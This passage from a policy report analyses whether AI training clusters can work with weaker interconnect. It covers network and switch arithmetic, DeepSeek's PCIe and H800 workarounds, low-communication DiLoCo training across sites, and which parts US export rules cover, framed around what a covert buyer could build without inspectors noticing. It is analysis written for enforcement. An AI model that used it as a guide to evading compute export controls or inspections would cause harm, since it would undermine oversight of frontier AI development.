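By the same arithmetic, one pass would take roughly 2.6 seconds on eight PCIe cards, compared with about 1.25 on eight modules. An H100 card that communicates through its expansion slot gets at most 64 gigabytes a second each way, so the 75-gigabyte exchange would take about 1.2 seconds. The cards also compute more slowly than the modules and would need 1.4 seconds for that part of the pass.

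Developers could avoid most of that exchange by limiting tensor parallelism to the two cards that share a bridge. Each card would then send about 11 gigabytes per pass, all of it over the bridge, in less than 0.04 seconds. But a model spread over 64 cards would need 32 pipeline stages instead of eight, some with two layers and some with three. At 32 passes per step, idle time would rise from 22% of the computing time to 97%. Narayanan and colleagues reduced such idle time by giving each accelerator several separate groups of layers. Because some cards would hold only two layers, the limit here is two groups per card. That would cut idle time to about 48% and double the pipeline traffic, which a 400-gigabit network could easily carry. So cards are workable for a dense model of this size, but they would be idle for longer than modules and take more skill to run.

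### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent large models are mixture-of-experts models. Some of their layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and the model routes each token to a few of them. This saves arithmetic because each token uses only a small part of the parameters. However, the experts sit on different accelerators, so the tokens have to travel to them and back.

The resulting traffic is an all-to-all, in which every accelerator sends different data to every other. At a width of 8,192, one token's activations take up 16 kilobytes. If each token goes to eight experts, all on other accelerators, its activations make eight trips out and eight back, and the backward pass requires the same number again. That comes to about 0.5 megabytes per token per layer. Tensor parallelism in the dense example sent 0.9 megabytes per token per layer, summed over the eight accelerators.

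The two amounts are of the same order, but the mixture-of-experts layer does much less arithmetic per token, so the accelerators have less computing to do while the exchange runs. The estimate is an upper limit, since some of the chosen experts will be on the token's own accelerator or on one that has already received the token. Switches can't shrink an all-to-all by adding numbers in transit, as they do in an all-reduce, because every recipient needs different data.

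Si and colleagues put this traffic between the tensor-parallel and data-parallel kinds. Part of it can overlap with computing, and their software sends data to nearby accelerators over NVLink while sending the rest over the network. A rack such as the NVL72 keeps more of the exchange on the fast links because 72 accelerators can hold many more experts than eight can. The larger group also allows more tensor parallelism, but the failure of one accelerator interrupts a larger share of the training run, according to *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025).

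A covert buyer who has only eight-accelerator servers or cards would therefore lose more on a mixture-of-experts model than on a dense one, unless its engineers found ways to cut the traffic. Engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek have worked on reducing this traffic.

### Counting switches and links

Most large clusters have switches arranged in layers, in a design called a fat tree or Clos network. In a non-blocking fat tree, any half of the accelerators can exchange data with the other half at full speed.

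A cluster might use switches with 64 ports of 400 gigabits per second and accelerators with one port each. Each switch in the bottom layer (a leaf) then uses 32 ports for accelerators and 32 for links to the next layer, the spine. A spine switch can reach at most 64 leaves, so two layers can connect at most 2,048 accelerators (64 × 32). A third layer, the core, raises the limit to 65,536.

For N accelerators, a two-layer tree needs 2N ports on the leaves and N on the spines, or 3N/64 switches with 64 ports each. A three-layer tree needs 5N/64. For 1,024 accelerators, that is 48 switches and 2,048 links, half of them between servers and leaves and half between leaves and spines. For 16,384, it is 1,280 switches and 49,152 links. Nvidia (2025) lists the same numbers in its reference design for clusters of H200 servers. In that design, going from 2,048 to 4,096 accelerators requires a third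 layer and raises the number of switches from 96 to 320.

If all the links are optical, the smaller cluster needs 4,096 transceivers, or four per accelerator, and the larger needs 98,304, or six per accelerator. Using copper for links within a rack or between neighbouring racks can reduce these numbers. So can using transceivers that serve two ports each, as on Nvidia's own H200 servers, where four transceivers connect all eight accelerators.

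These counts leave out the storage and management networks. Nvidia's design also uses InfiniBand for the storage network, which gives each server at least 40 gigabytes a second.

### Building it with fewer parts

The fastest data-centre switches described in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) handle 51.2 terabits a second, which is 128 ports of 400 gigabits. Using them would halve the number of switches needed from 1,280 to 640.

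Araujo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Microsoft and three hardware companies, describe a further saving. A switch with 64 ports at 800 gigabits can run as 512 ports at 100 gigabits. If every network card also splits its 800-gigabit port into eight, each eighth can go to a separate network, or plane. Together, eight planes carry as much traffic as one 800-gigabit network, but each needs only two layers, because a two-layer tree of 512-port switches can reach 512 × 256 = 131,072 accelerators. According to the paper, this takes a third fewer optics and two-fifths fewer switches than a three-layer network. That matches the formulas above, in which two layers need three switch ports and four transceivers per accelerator port, and three layers need five switch ports and six transceivers.

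Alternatively, the buyer can accept less bandwidth between distant accelerators, which engineers call oversubscription. If 48 of the 64 ports on each leaf switch connect to accelerators and 16 connect to the links above it, traffic leaving the leaf has a third of the full bandwidth. The gradient exchange in the worked example would then take up to 0.26 seconds instead of 0.09, which is still small next to the 4.3 seconds of computing.

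| Network for 16,384 accelerators at 400 Gb/s each | Switches | Links | Transceivers if all links are optical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-port switches, full bandwidth | 1,280 | 49,152 | 98,304 |
| 64-port switches, a third of the bandwidth above the leaves | 599 | 27,328 | 54,656 |
| 128-port switches, full bandwidth | 640 | 49,152 | 98,304 |
| The same larger switches, two planes of 200 Gb/s | 384 | 32,768 | 65,536 |

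The last row counts two 200-gigabit links as one link, because they need about the same optics.

Buyers can also leave out connections that a training run hardly uses. In many clusters, the first accelerator of every server connects to one leaf switch, the second to another, and so on, in groups called rails. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a working cluster in which each rail has its own four spine switches and no switches join the rails, so data can change rails only inside a server. This design needs fewer switches and simpler wiring, but it is slightly slower unless the developers arrange the work to avoid traffic between rails.

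An inspector therefore can't assume a fixed number of switches per accelerator. To join 50,000 H100s at full bandwidth, a buyer would need about 3,900 of the 64-port switches and 150,000 links. With the newest switches and four planes of 100 gigabits, it would need about 1,200 switches. If it split the accelerators into separate clusters of 2,048 or fewer, it would need about 2,300 of the 64-port switches, but no single training run could use all 50,000 accelerators. A purchase of 1,200 of the newest switches could serve 50,000 accelerators, a much smaller number at a higher speed, or an ordinary cloud business.

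### Networks that companies have built

Published designs have moved towards fewer layers and larger switches, in line with that arithmetic. The supercomputer that Narayanan and colleagues used in 2021 had three layers and 850 InfiniBand switches for servers with eight A100s. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, published MegaScale, a system for training on more than 10,000 accelerators. It used three layers of Ethernet switches with 64 ports of 400 gigabits, the same kind of network as in the count above.

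In the same year, Alibaba's paper on its HPN network described how the company connected about 15,000 accelerators with only two layers by giving each server links to two planes. So Chinese cloud companies were using multi-plane Ethernet two years before OpenAI published its version.

Meta also described its Ethernet training network in 2024, and the design tolerated a great deal of oversubscription. For Llama 3, the links between zones of the network carried a seventh of the full bandwidth, and Si and colleagues write that Meta raised this to 1 in 2.8 for the network that trained Llama 4. That network joins more than 100,000 accelerators, with three layers inside each building and direct links between the top layers of neighbouring buildings. The delay between accelerators is seven times as long between racks of one zone as within a rack, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long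 between buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), another Meta paper, covers training models with up to 900 billion active parameters on this network.

Meta's choice matters for a covert buyer because it shows that one of the world's largest training clusters does not have a non-blocking network. Its developers keep the heaviest traffic inside zones, so a little over a third of full bandwidth is enough between them.

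OpenAI and Microsoft chose full bandwidth and many planes. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) says the company uses the multi-plane method, with a protocol called MRC, on all its largest GB200 clusters, including the one at Abilene, and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers. Araujo and colleagues describe two GB200 clusters with 800-gigabit cards, one with four planes and one with eight. One of their training jobs used 75,000 accelerators.

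Much of the paper is about failures, because OpenAI's training networks have millions of links. Before MRC, a failed link between a server and its first switch would stop the whole job. With MRC, when a faulty transceiver interrupted four links several times during a job on 50,000 accelerators, training slowed by about 25% for a minute and then recovered. But if the transceiver on the network card itself fails, all the card's planes go down together and the job loses the connection. A covert buyer with a simpler network would face more interruptions of this kind and would have to go back to a checkpoint more often.

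Smaller clusters are closer to Nvidia's standard designs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes one with 504 B200 accelerators in 63 servers, including three spares. It uses InfiniBand for training, 200-gigabit Ethernet for storage and a separate Ethernet network for management. Nvidia's designs for its newest servers are larger and faster. The B300 design uses Nvidia's 800-gigabit InfiniBand, and the GB200 design extends past 128 racks, or 9,216 accelerators. A rack still needs many outside connections even when a scale-up network links its 72 accelerators. Cisco's design for the GB300 NVL72 has 72 links of 400 gigabits from each rack to each network plane.

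### InfiniBand and Ethernet

All these clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card write directly into another machine's memory without involving that machine's CPU. InfiniBand was designed around RDMA, and Ethernet gained it later through a standard called RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet).

InfiniBand and RoCE ports run at the same raw speeds, 400 or 800 gigabits per second, but the two networks behave differently under load. InfiniBand switches can steer traffic around busy links and add up numbers during an all-reduce. In an ordinary RoCE network, each transfer follows a single path. Two large transfers may share one link while others sit idle, and the whole training step then waits for the slower one. RoCE networks also usually rely on a mechanism that pauses senders when a switch's buffers fill up, and a pause can hold back unrelated traffic.

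*NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) says that operators have achieved high performance with RoCE through careful tuning, but that this approach is reaching its limits at hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Nvidia has an interest in that conclusion because it sells both InfiniBand and an improved Ethernet, but OpenAI reached a similar one. MRC spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths. Packets can arrive in any order because each one carries the memory address where its data belongs.

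Araujo and colleagues measured about 770 gigabits a second between two machines over this kind of Ethernet, or 96% of the rated speed. In a test on 42,000 accelerators, in which servers exchanged data with their neighbours, each network card carried up to 92 of its 100 gigabytes a second. These tests did not include an InfiniBand cluster for comparison. The team also had no large deployment on which to compare MRC directly with plain RoCE, so it compared them on two small test clusters it had built, one with 64 accelerators.

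A buyer who can't get InfiniBand can still build a network for a frontier-scale run. Meta trained Llama 4 on RoCE, and OpenAI trained its recent frontier models on Ethernet with MRC. OpenAI and its partners have published the MRC specification for anyone to use, and at least three companies make network cards that support it. A smaller operator could use ordinary RoCE if it had engineers who know how to tune it, since the worst problems occur in large clusters.

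## Can a weaker network be made good enough?

Engineers can make up for slow links with better software, or by designing the model around them. How far this works matters for enforcement, because controls on interconnect are based on the assumption that accelerators without it can't train a large model. The Chinese company DeepSeek has tested that assumption, first with a cluster of PCIe cards and later with modules that had slower NVLink than the H100. Other groups have trained single models across several sites over ordinary internet connections.

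### Ten thousand PCIe cards

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of 10,000 A100 cards built in 2021. Popular models of the time mostly had fewer than a billion parameters, and the designers judged that these cards would be good enough for them. Each server has eight A100 cards and one 200-gigabit InfiniBand card for both training and storage traffic, which gives each accelerator a share of 25 gigabits a second. Nvidia's own A100 server, the DGX A100, has nine network cards of the same speed.

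| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX A100 design |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 600 GB/s within each pair of cards | 600 GB/s among all eight modules |
| Measured 16-bit matrix speed per accelerator (trillion operations a second) | 220 | 263 |
| Power per server | 2,500 W | 4,200 W |
| Switches for 10,000 accelerators | 122 | 1,320 |
| Network cost (relative units) | 350 | 4,000 |
| Server cost (same units) | 11,250 | 19,000 |

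The company added the NVLink bridges only when it began to train large language models. It saved switches by building two separate two-layer fat trees with a few links between them, instead of one three-layer tree. Storage servers connect to both trees. The scheduling software allows at most one job to span both trees, and arranges that job so that only one pair of servers exchanges data between them.

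The all-reduce needed the most work. In Nvidia's standard communication library, data passes from accelerator to accelerator, and on these servers each piece crosses the PCIe connections almost twice in each direction. DeepSeek wrote its own library, HFReduce, which copies the gradients into main memory once, adds them up on the CPUs, exchanges the sums with other servers and copies the totals back. The accelerators can keep computing meanwhile. In tests on 16 to 1,440 accelerators, HFReduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes a second between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for Nvidia's library. A version that uses the bridges exceeded 10 gigabytes a second. With help from AMD and Nvidia, DeepSeek's engineers traced part of the problem to a limitation in AMD's CPUs.

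Pipeline parallelism caused a different problem, because eight accelerators needed the single network card at the same time. The engineers assigned the eight to different copies of the model so that they would send their activations at different times.

An and colleagues tested two language models on the cluster. Training a dense model with 13 billion parameters on 512 cards instead of 64 cut the time per step from 64.1 to 9.7 seconds. They report this as 91% efficiency, but eight times the hardware made the run 6.6 times faster, which is 83%. A mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters kept 93% efficiency when they went from 40 cards to 320, and 76% at 640.

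DeepSeek claims its cluster delivers 80% of the DGX design's performance at half the cost. About two-thirds of the saving comes from cheaper servers and a third from the smaller network. The 80% figure is weak evidence about the network, however, because it rests largely on how fast single accelerators multiply matrices. The scaling tests are better evidence, but they stop at 640 cards and models of 16 billion parameters. DeepSeek concluded that the cluster met the needs of early large language models and had reached the limit of what PCIe cards could do. Its next design gives every accelerator its own network card, because mixture-of-experts training depends on fast all-to-all exchanges.

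Fire-Flyer shows that a buyer can run 10,000 cards as one installation on a little over 3 megawatts and use it to train many mid-sized models. It does not prove that all 10,000 could train one frontier model together.

### What slower NVLink cost DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 module that Nvidia made to comply with an American limit on interconnect speed. The H800's NVLink runs at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, counting both directions. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain how the company designed the model around the slower link.

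DeepSeek's main change was to give up tensor parallelism in training. In the 70-billion-parameter example above, the tensor-parallel exchange took 0.17 seconds on an H100's NVLink, about 15% of the computing time. On an H800 it would take about 0.38 seconds, or a third of the computing time. DeepSeek instead divided V3 by layers and by experts. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion.

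That moved the burden to the all-to-all exchange between experts, which the company reduced in several ways:

- Each token uses eight of 256 experts, in addition to one that every token shares. The engineers put the 256 experts on eight servers, 32 to a server, and built the model so that a token's eight experts sit on at most four of them. A token crosses the network once per server, and NVLink passes it on to the right accelerators. In the worst case this means four network trips instead of eight.
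- Tokens travel to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, though the results still return in 16 bits. This removes a quarter of the round trip.
- The training schedule, called DualPipe, runs this communication while the accelerators compute something else.
- Each server has eight 400-gigabit network cards, one per accelerator, as in an H100 server.

These measures used up to 20 of the processing units on each H800 for communication instead of training. An H100 has 132 such units, so if the H800 has the same number, up to 15% of them were lost to training. Some of that communication work would have been necessary on an H100 too. Idle time in the pipeline also took about 2 of the 19.9 seconds in each step.

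Zhao and colleagues report that V3's training ran at 43.7% of the accelerators' rated 16-bit speed overall, close to what Narayanan and colleagues achieved on A100s with full NVLink. This comparison makes the H800 look somewhat better than it is, because V3's training did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's rated speed is twice as high. At the measured rate of 273 billion tokens a day, training on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days.

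There was no matching run on H100s, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how much the slower links affected training. But a 2,048-accelerator cluster with those links still trained a model that was competitive when DeepSeek released it. A buyer with H100 modules on baseboards would have faster links within each server than DeepSeek had.

### Training that rarely synchronizes

DeepSeek's accelerators still exchanged data at every step. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which lets groups of accelerators work alone for long stretches. Each group, here called a site, holds a complete copy of the model and has ordinary fast links inside it. A round of training has four stages:

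1. All the sites start with the same parameters, θ, and each has its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy by itself for H steps, using a standard training algorithm. The copies drift apart because they see different data.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The sites average these differences: Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ), where M is the number of sites and θₘ the parameters at site m.
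4. The system treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ, with momentum, so that part of the movement from earlier rounds carries over. Every site then starts the next round from the new θ.

Without momentum and at full step size, stage 4 would replace θ with the average of the sites' parameters. In the original experiments, momentum produced much better models.

In the 70-billion-parameter example, a site of 1,024 H100s computes for 4.3 seconds per step. The parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so over a 5-gigabit internet link the site needs 3.7 minutes to upload the differences and another 3.7 to download the result. If it synchronized after every step, it would spend a hundred times as long communicating as computing. If it synchronized every 500 steps, it would compute for 36 minutes and communicate for seven and a half, which is 17% of the total time. The startup Prime Intellect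 had a similar schedule when it trained the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 in 2024. Its machines worked alone for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for seven, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

Later versions of DiLoCo remove most of the waiting. Streaming DiLoCo splits the parameters into fragments and synchronizes them at staggered times while training continues, which spreads out the traffic. Compression makes each message smaller. Epoch AI estimates that together these methods cut the bandwidth needed about 100-fold compared with exchanging full gradients at every step.

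*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also removed the need for sites to keep pace with each other. Each site sends fragments of the model to a central program, which runs on CPUs and merges whatever has arrived within a short window, so a site that fails or runs slowly no longer holds up the rest. In the main tests, the model was split into 24 fragments, each due for merging every 24 steps. The method also worked on a mixture of two generations of Google's accelerators, the slowest of which lagged the fastest by 18%, plus a further 10% that the researchers added on purpose. A covert buyer with an assortment of accelerators would also have to deal with differences in speed.

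### What the method costs in quality

The copies learn less from the same data than one synchronized model would. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes this loss to stage 3, where averaging copies that have drifted apart gives a worse update. The evidence on the size of this loss is mixed.

In a small test with two machines, *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 34.1 with standard training, 35.4 with DiLoCo when the machines exchanged data every 128 steps, and 36.4 when they did so every 512 steps. With four machines, the 128-step version did better than standard training (33.3 against 34.1), so differences of about a point may be noise.

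For larger models, Epoch AI interprets a 2025 study of how DiLoCo scales to mean that training at eight sites instead of one reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If this pattern held, training at 10,000 sites would take about six times as much compute to match the quality of training at one.

Google's results are more favourable. Douillard and colleagues compared training across eight sites with standard training, on dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters, and found no clear difference on benchmarks. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), the company's announcement, gives averages of 64.1% for the new method and 64.4% for the standard one. Benchmark averages are coarse, though, and might not show a moderate loss of training efficiency. The Google team also says the method compares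 better with standard training as models grow. If so, the 1.5 figure may be too pessimistic for a frontier model, but no public run is large enough to confirm that.

### The largest runs so far

| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Links between sites | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2026 | 12 billion | Four regions of the United States | 2–5 Gb/s | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronization |
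| Pluralis | 7.5 billion | More than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs | Internet | Model split between the machines |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | More than 70 contributors | Internet | Close to Llama 2 70B on benchmarks |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 48 A100s in five data centres | About 0.9 Gb/s up, 1.3 down | About 65% of the speed of co-located machines; stopped early |

Google's announcement describes the 12-billion-parameter run. It also says that training across eight data centres would need 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198, but that comparison comes from a simulation.

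Covenant-72B is the most informative of the four because its developers trained a large model to completion. *Covenant-72B* (2026) calls the model "broadly competitive" with centrally trained models of about the same size, and Observer's *The Fight Over Data Centers* (2026) says it came close to Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that was almost three years old by then. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, says that each contributor had to run eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators, which rent for about $50 an hour.

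Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, instead ran Orion-100B as a pipeline across the internet, so that no participant had to hold the whole model. Each of the 16 stages ran on a single A100, and there were three copies of the pipeline. To make this possible, Macrocosmos shrank the activations passed between stages by a factor of 64, from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes.

The 65% figure is the company's own and may exclude the time the network spent merging parameters, which was 22 minutes in every 122. Including that time would lower the speed to about 53%. The run also covered only 1.1 billion tokens in two days. At its rate of 9,000 tokens a second, training on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, would take seven years. Cruz calls the run a demonstration that the system works, and it is weak evidence about the quality of a finished model.

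Pluralis also splits its model between machines, which lets consumer hardware take part. 0G, a company that sells decentralized computing, says its DiLoCoX software reached a model size of 107 billion parameters in 2025 with 357 times less communication than an ordinary all-reduce. 0G describes DiLoCoX as a training framework, whereas Covenant has a model that can be downloaded.

All of these runs used far less compute than frontier training runs. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet-based pretraining runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds the results promising mainly for models of a few billion parameters and says that clear measurements of the cost at larger scale are missing.

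### Can many small clusters replace one large one?

Epoch AI is optimistic that bandwidth will not limit decentralized projects. It still expects them to stay behind the frontier this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies won't gather enough accelerators. A state that has already acquired tens of thousands of accelerators doesn't face that shortage, so the forecast is less reassuring about such a state than about volunteers.

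If a state split 50,000 H100s among 25 sites of 2,000, each site would draw about 3.5 megawatts at Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5, about as much as Fire-Flyer. If the quality loss is equivalent to dividing the computing power by 1.5 for every eightfold increase in the number of sites, the 25 sites would do the work of about 27,000 H100s in one place. Eight sites of 6,250 would do the work of about 33,000. If Google's results carry over to larger models, eight sites would lose almost nothing.

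Sites of 2,000 accelerators would need only two layers of switches, but every site would still need baseboards and fast internal links.

Under DiLoCo, each site has to hold the whole model, which limits how small a site can be. Training algorithms commonly store about 12 bytes per parameter (four each for the parameter and two running averages). A model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would take up about 8 terabytes, or the memory of 100 H100s, before counting activations. Individuals with one server each couldn't hold it unless they split the model as Orion does, but a site with 2,000 accelerators could easily hold it.

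The calculation depends on a method that nobody has publicly used at this scale, and a failed attempt would waste months of computing, so a cautious government might prefer one large site. But inspectors who find no very large sites can't conclude that no large run is under way. Epoch AI similarly concludes that domestic rules that depend on training happening in large data centres can cover only models too big for decentralized projects.

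### Do the newest models need rack-scale links?

Most of the evidence so far concerns dense or fairly small models. Leading developers now train on rack-scale systems such as the GB200 NVL72, and Huawei sells a system that joins 384 of its own accelerators with optical links. Large mixture-of-experts models, long documents and reinforcement learning might depend on such systems, in which case a buyer with eight-accelerator servers would fall behind however good its engineers were.

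DeepSeek-V3 shows that a large mixture-of-experts model can be pretrained on a weaker network. Its cluster connected at most eight accelerators by NVLink, at less than half the speed of the H100's NVLink. This is one result, from a cluster of 2,048 accelerators, and later models may be considerably larger. Training such a model across distant sites is less certain to work, because each site has to balance the load among experts without seeing the others' data. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked, which they considered potentially surprising, but their largest example had about a tenth of V3's active parameters.

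The rack has a clearer advantage in running a finished model. V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s, so the experts have to be spread over several servers. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast the model could produce text for one user if communication were the only limit. The maximum is 67 tokens a second with one 400-gigabit network card per accelerator, and about 1,200 on an NVL72. Both figures are theoretical, and a technique that predicts several tokens at once raised DeepSeek's actual speed by a factor of 1.8.

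This matters for training because developers now put much of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. An attempt of 100,000 tokens would take 25 minutes at 67 tokens a second and less than a minute and a half at 1,200. A developer could run more attempts in parallel to produce the same total, but each round of learning would still take longer. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating samples a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning.

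On the other hand, the attempts don't depend on each other, so servers that each run a complete copy of the model need little communication between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* says attempts are easier to spread out than pretraining. Developers can also let the machines that write attempts use a version of the model that is a few updates old. Prime Intellect did this in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, using attempts from more than 800 machines on the internet. Writing the attempts used four times as much compute as the training. A model of that size is much easier to run on small servers than V3, so the run doesn't show how well the approach works for a very large model.

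Splitting one long text across several accelerators, called context parallelism, adds network traffic. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) tested this with a context of 132,000 tokens. Ordinary training was more than 20 times slower over 300-megabit internet links than over a 100-gigabit network. With compressed messages, the model trained over the slow links predicted text as well as the centrally trained one. The model had only 800 million parameters and eight layers. A covert site would need such compression less, because it could keep each text within one server or among neighbouring servers with 400-gigabit cards.

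These results suggest that rack-scale links make large models faster and cheaper to run, and probably speed up reinforcement learning, but that a developer can train large models without them. The companies with the largest models publish little about what they would lose by using older servers, so the size of that loss at the 2026 frontier is unknown.

### Engineers in place of bandwidth

The workarounds mainly require skilled labour. An and colleagues write that several dozen in-house developers produced Fire-Flyer's software for a fraction of the price of the servers. Besides HFReduce, the developers wrote a training framework, a distributed file system and a scheduler. By 2024 the company had spent four years designing, building and running the cluster. The company estimated that the smaller network saved the equivalent of 16% of the price of the whole DGX design, so for a cluster of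 10,000 accelerators the engineers probably saved more than they cost.

DeepSeek has since released some of this work, including its scheduler and the communication library for mixture-of-experts training. Later builders can start from that code, but must still adapt it to their own hardware and find the faults that appear only at scale.

Macrocosmos, a smaller team, made its first attempt in June 2025 with a 15-billion-parameter model, which failed almost immediately because of overload and attacks by hostile participants. The developers went back to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and ran more than 700 experiments before they scaled up again. A covert group would not have to admit strangers to its network but would face the same engineering problems with fewer people to solve them.

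## Which of these parts do export rules cover?

Skilled engineers can make up for a good deal of missing bandwidth, but they still need switches, network cards and boards. How openly a covert buyer can shop for these depends partly on which need an export licence.

The United States has the most detailed rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Commerce Control List, where each kind of product has an entry number such as 3A090. An entry sets technical limits and names the destinations that require a licence. Goods that come under American rules but fit no entry are classified as EAR99. Exporters can usually send these to China without a licence, unless the buyer or the intended use triggers another rule.

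The entries described here are from eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online edition, as of 12 August 2026. A November 2026 rule has since changed some licence requirements for accelerators.

### Accelerators and the machines that contain them

Entry 3A090 covers accelerators. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers being processed. An H100 module performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The entry's upper tier starts at 4,800. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 4,992, just above that threshold.

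Chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more also belong in the upper tier if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area) is high. Without this second test, a designer could split one large accelerator into several small ones that each stay below 4,800. A lower tier covers somewhat weaker chips, and a separate paragraph covers high-bandwidth memory that has not yet been joined to a processor.

These tests measure the chip, so they apply equally to PCIe cards and modules. Entry 4A090 covers computers, assemblies and components that contain at least one chip above the limits. A baseboard with eight modules, the server around it and a complete NVL72 rack therefore all need a licence wherever the accelerators do, and that licence also covers the switch chips and cables inside.

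Some of these machines also fit other entries, often because they encrypt data. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine entries in October 2023 so that a machine with a controlled accelerator needs the same licence whichever entry it falls under. One .z paragraph covers equipment for connecting computers, but only if the equipment itself reaches the limits set for accelerators.

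American rules also apply to accelerators made abroad, including Nvidia's, which are made in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item needs an American licence if its manufacture depended on certain American technology and it falls under one of a list of entries. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces the list for advanced computing, which consists of 3A090, 4A090 and the .z paragraphs and omits the entry for network equipment. A switch made abroad can still come under American rules, for example if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of its value, but many foreign switches will not.

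### The limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth

BIS once controlled accelerators partly by how fast they could exchange data. Its first rule on these chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence for China only if an accelerator was both powerful and able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second in total over its connections to other chips, excluding ordinary memory. The A100's NVLink connections alone reach 600.

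Nvidia slowed the links on the A800 and H800, which it sold in China, but kept their arithmetic speed. Both chips had 400 gigabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth. The H800's PCIe connection adds 128 gigabytes a second, for a total of 528, which is still below the export limit.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the bandwidth condition and adopted the current tests of TPP and performance density, which it said simplified the calculations. The change also extended the controls to the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3, because that chip has about the same TPP as the H100.

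Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, kept the H100's full NVLink bandwidth of 900 gigabytes a second but had only about 15% of its arithmetic performance. Its TPP of 2,368 was just under one of the limits in the lower tier. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. The government imposed this requirement in a letter to the company, without putting a bandwidth limit back into entry 3A090.

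### Switches, network cards and cables

The main entry for the scale-out network, 4A003.g, covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of computers through external connections that carry more than 2.0 gigabytes a second per link in one direction.

The limit of two gigabytes a second equals 16 gigabits a second. A 400-gigabit port carries 25 times as much, and even the 25-gigabit ports common in ordinary servers exceed the limit. Speed alone no longer separates cluster equipment from other data-centre equipment, so the scope of the entry depends on what a product was designed for.

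A note to the entry exempts four kinds of equipment:

- internal connections, such as backplanes and buses
- passive connections, which would include plain copper cables and optical fibre
- "network access controllers"
- "communication channel controllers"

The last two are formal terms for devices that connect a computer to a network, so network cards appear to be exempt.

An exporter needs a licence to send 4A003.g equipment to China. The eCFR lists a national security control on it, which BIS's country chart applies to China. The two licence exceptions, one of them only for shipments worth up to $5,000, apply to a group of countries that excludes China. Slower equipment that still exceeds 80 megabytes a second falls under entry 4A994.j, which has only an anti-terrorism control. That control affects sales to countries such as North Korea, but generally not to civilian buyers in China.

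Makers normally classify their own products and can ask BIS for a ruling. InfiniBand switches are the closest match to 4A003.g because they are mostly used to join servers into clusters. Ethernet switches are harder to classify because the same model might serve a bank, a cloud provider or a training cluster, and its maker could argue that it was not specially designed for combining computers. Notes in the Control List require exporters to check equipment with local-network functions against the telecommunications entries too. Many switches and network cards also encrypt traffic, which makes the encryption entries relevant.

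BIS has spread networking equipment over several entries. The conditions of its programme for approved foreign data centres, as reprinted on the trade regulation site CustomsMobile, define "advanced networking equipment" as items in 4A003.g, in 5A001 (telecommunications), or in 5A002.a and 5A992.a (encryption). Licence requirements differ widely among these entries. Entry 5A992 has little effect on civilian sales to China, and exporters can often ship 5A002 items under a standing exception.

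To be approved under the programme, data centres had to show that they did not depend on networking equipment from companies headquartered in China and similar countries. The condition was meant to keep Chinese equipment out, as is the proposed American ban on Chinese transceivers. The November 2026 rule abolished the programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

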